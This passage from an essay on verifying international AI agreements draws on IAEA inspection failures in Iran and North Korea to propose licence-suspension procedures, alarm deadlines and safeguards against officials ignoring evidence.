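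In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA's cameras removed. Its director general warned that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the old recordings if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. The interruption lasted longer, and while inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium, they could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran had.

Leaving recordings with the operator protects its secrets, but inspectors can use them only as long as the operator cooperates. At an AI laboratory, daily cryptographic commitments would expose a substituted recording but wouldn't restore a lost one. A three-week gap would also be far too long, since a laboratory with 10,000 chips could finish seven runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

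A separate investigation led to the second finding. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three undeclared locations and found uranium particles from human activity, according to the IAEA (2025). They did not visit a fourth because it had been cleared and levelled so thoroughly that they expected to learn nothing there. The board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 telling Iran to cooperate, and on 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is the text of that decision. It cites Iran's failure to credibly explain the particles and leaves the timing of a report to the Security Council to be decided later.

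On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The inspectors left the country by the end of the month, and on 2 July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, according to the IAEA (2026).

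American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war, and both sides were still exchanging strikes in September. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the resolution, and their statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), describes the delay of more than a year as a show of patience that Iran failed to take advantage of. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the resolution, can veto them. The Council met on 27 October, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, again asked Iran for access.

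He did not get it. By mid-November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station since the 2025 bombing, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Nobody outside Iran had verified what happened to its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity, and inspectors should normally check such material every month. The agency didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

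Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also worried about the confidentiality of inspections, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The four Western governments replied that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Both positions could be correct, because a site may be safe enough to enter while its owner fears, with some reason, that an inspector's report would help someone decide what to attack next.

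The bombing wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants but also ended the checks on the uranium they had produced. The stockpile may be buried under rubble or sitting in a new tunnel, and outside observers can't tell which. An attack on an AI laboratory could leave even more uncertainty, because copies of the weights could be anywhere.

### North Korea's two expulsions

North Korea let in IAEA inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it stayed in the treaty and let inspectors monitor its frozen reactors. It expelled them in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another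 deal. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested a second bomb the next month.

The inspectors had done their job in 1992, and the expulsions were clear warnings. Other governments failed to prevent the first test, even though they had nearly four years after the first expulsion to do so.

### Is a warning worth having if nobody enforces the rules?

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, favours an international agency for AI but doesn't expect it to prevent crises by itself. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* argues that such an agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. The IAEA largely had that kind of access and reputation in Iran, and few people doubted its main conclusions, but Iran was still bombed. An agency that establishes the facts still can't decide what to do about a state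 that refuses to follow the rules.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether it had decided to build a weapon. In AI, they might track the ten largest data centres but not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research. Such a change might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although Brundage says nobody yet knows whether the most dangerous steps will be that quick. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help watch for them.

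Akash Wasil, who co-wrote *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also co-wrote *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which examines nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, including past cases of non-compliance. It concludes that an AI agreement needs effective enforcement and reasons for states to join, as well as strong verification. This fits Brundage's conclusion. A treaty that funds better sensors but postpones deciding how to respond to what they detect leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved.

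Even so, early warning has some value without enforcement. Governments that learn of a prohibited run can stop selling chips to the country responsible, protect their power grids and banks against AI-assisted hacking, or offer a deal before the model is finished. They can't do any of this if they first learn of the run when someone uses the model. The value depends heavily on how early the warning comes, though, and an AI inspectorate might give only days of warning, whereas the 2015 deal aimed for a year. A warning could also make matters worse if rival governments responded by starting prohibited runs of their own.

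### Suspending a licence

Because a licensed operator needs permission to continue, an AI inspectorate, unlike the IAEA, can stop an experiment first and argue about what the evidence means afterwards. A sensible deadline for resolving an alarm would be a tenth of the time the laboratory's chips would need for a prohibited run. For 10,000 chips and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about seven hours. The 256 chips in the deception experiment would need about 11 days to reach the MIRI draft's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors there would have about 27 hours.

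The licence could set out the steps in advance:

1. When a check fails, inspectors repeat it on different hardware and software. The job continues.
2. If the second check also fails, the job stops and its latest checkpoint goes under seal. The operator has until the deadline to produce records and explain the mismatch.
3. If the operator can't explain it, or refuses access, it must switch off all the chips in the hall and let inspectors seal them. The licence is suspended.
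4. A governing council reviews the evidence within, say, 30 days, and restores, changes or revokes the licence.

At the error rates in the earlier example, only one or two alarms a year would get past the first step, so honest researchers would lose little time. But timing starts only when someone notices a problem, and Anthropic's isolation failure went unnoticed for about seven months.

Refusing access should suspend the licence, whatever the reason. The operator might say that the hall is unsafe after a fire, or that its government fears an attack. Either may be true, but it wouldn't justify keeping the chips running. A meter on the power line outside the fence could show whether they were off, even if nobody could go inside. Iran's case was more worrying partly because uranium, unlike chips, can't be switched off.

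None of these steps can physically stop a government that locks inspectors out and turns the power back on. Designers have suggested chips that stop working unless they receive a new authorisation code every few days. Withholding the codes would halt a laboratory's computing without anyone entering it. Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. Until better ones exist, the last resort is pressure from other countries, and revoking a licence mainly gives them a clear signal to apply it.

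The vetoes in the MIRI draft would let the United States and China each block a finding against its own laboratory. Reversing the default would help. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no country could veto their return. They came back in September 2025, but Russia and China disputed the legality, and Iran did not readmit the inspectors. Similarly, a suspension imposed on an AI laboratory could stay in force until the AI council voted to lift it, with no vote for the state under investigation. A hostile government could then prolong a suspension to hold back a rival, so an independent panel should be able to end one when the evidence clearly points to a faulty chip.

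### Officials who don't want to know

Every part of this process depends on people who may prefer not to find a violation. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 arms control essay *After Detection—What?*. A government that acknowledges a breach has to respond, which may mean giving up a popular treaty or paying for new weapons. It can avoid both by deciding that the evidence is inconclusive.

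An anomaly usually has a plausible innocent explanation. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. At an AI laboratory, the innocent explanation could be a faulty chip. Officials might be especially willing to accept this explanation if the laboratory was close to a valuable safety result or if a finding would end the whole agreement.

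Governments can also ignore evidence that a state is complying. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded that month, partly on the grounds that Iraq had such a programme, and found none.

An inspectorate can make both errors harder to commit. Before an experiment begins, inspectors and the operator could write down which results would count as a violation, so that nobody can change the definition afterwards. The inspectorate could also publish the number and age of open alarms without revealing any secrets. Findlay similarly recommends that the IAEA make public its annual report on how states carry out their safeguards obligations. A council could still vote to accept a weak excuse, but it would have to do so on the record, and the age of the alarm would be public.
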